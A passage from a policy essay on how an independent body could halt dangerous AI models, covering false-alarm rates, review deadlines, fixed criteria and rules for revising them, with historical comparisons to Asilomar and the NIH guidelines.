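False alarms are another problem. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and a test flags 90 per cent of the dangerous models and 10 per cent of the safe ones. The judge would stop 18 dangerous models and 98 safe ones, so about five stops in six would be mistakes. Preventing 18 disasters could easily be worth the delays, but developers would use every mistake to argue for a weaker rule. Retesting the flagged models with an equally accurate test whose errors were independent would reduce the stops to about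 16 dangerous models and 10 safe ones. The Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* favours "speed bumps" over a complete pause, and a short wait for a retest would be a speed bump of this kind.

A deadline would make the judge rule within, say, 60 days. The 1974 commission on fetal research had four months to report and did so, while several halts without deadlines went unresolved for years. The main objection is that if work may continue once time runs out, a developer can gain by withholding data, so the clock should start only when the judge has everything it asked for. The judge might also know little more on day 60 than on day one, and should then be able to extend the halt once, if it publishes its reasons.

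Criteria fixed beforehand would stop a company from choosing its standard after seeing the result, as xAI did when it exempted its coding model. But nobody can foresee every danger. According to an article in Issues in Science and Technology, scientists and engineers have never been good at predicting how society will use their inventions. OpenAI paused in July because of a break-in, not because a model had reached a threshold. The judge would therefore need some power to stop a model for a reason the criteria don't cover, which restores some of the discretion that fixed criteria are meant to remove.

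A rule for changing the criteria could let the judge tighten them immediately but loosen them only in public, on new evidence about the risk, and for models that the developer has not yet trained. Anthropic's narrowing of its security standard eight days before a release was public but would have failed the other two conditions. Under such a rule, a mistaken limit would take longer to correct. NIH was slow to relax its 1976 guidelines partly because they had no clear procedure for revision, and a limit on AI could become obsolete within months. Regular reviews would help, but only if the criteria are legally binding, since a company that dislikes a voluntary rule can drop the whole policy.
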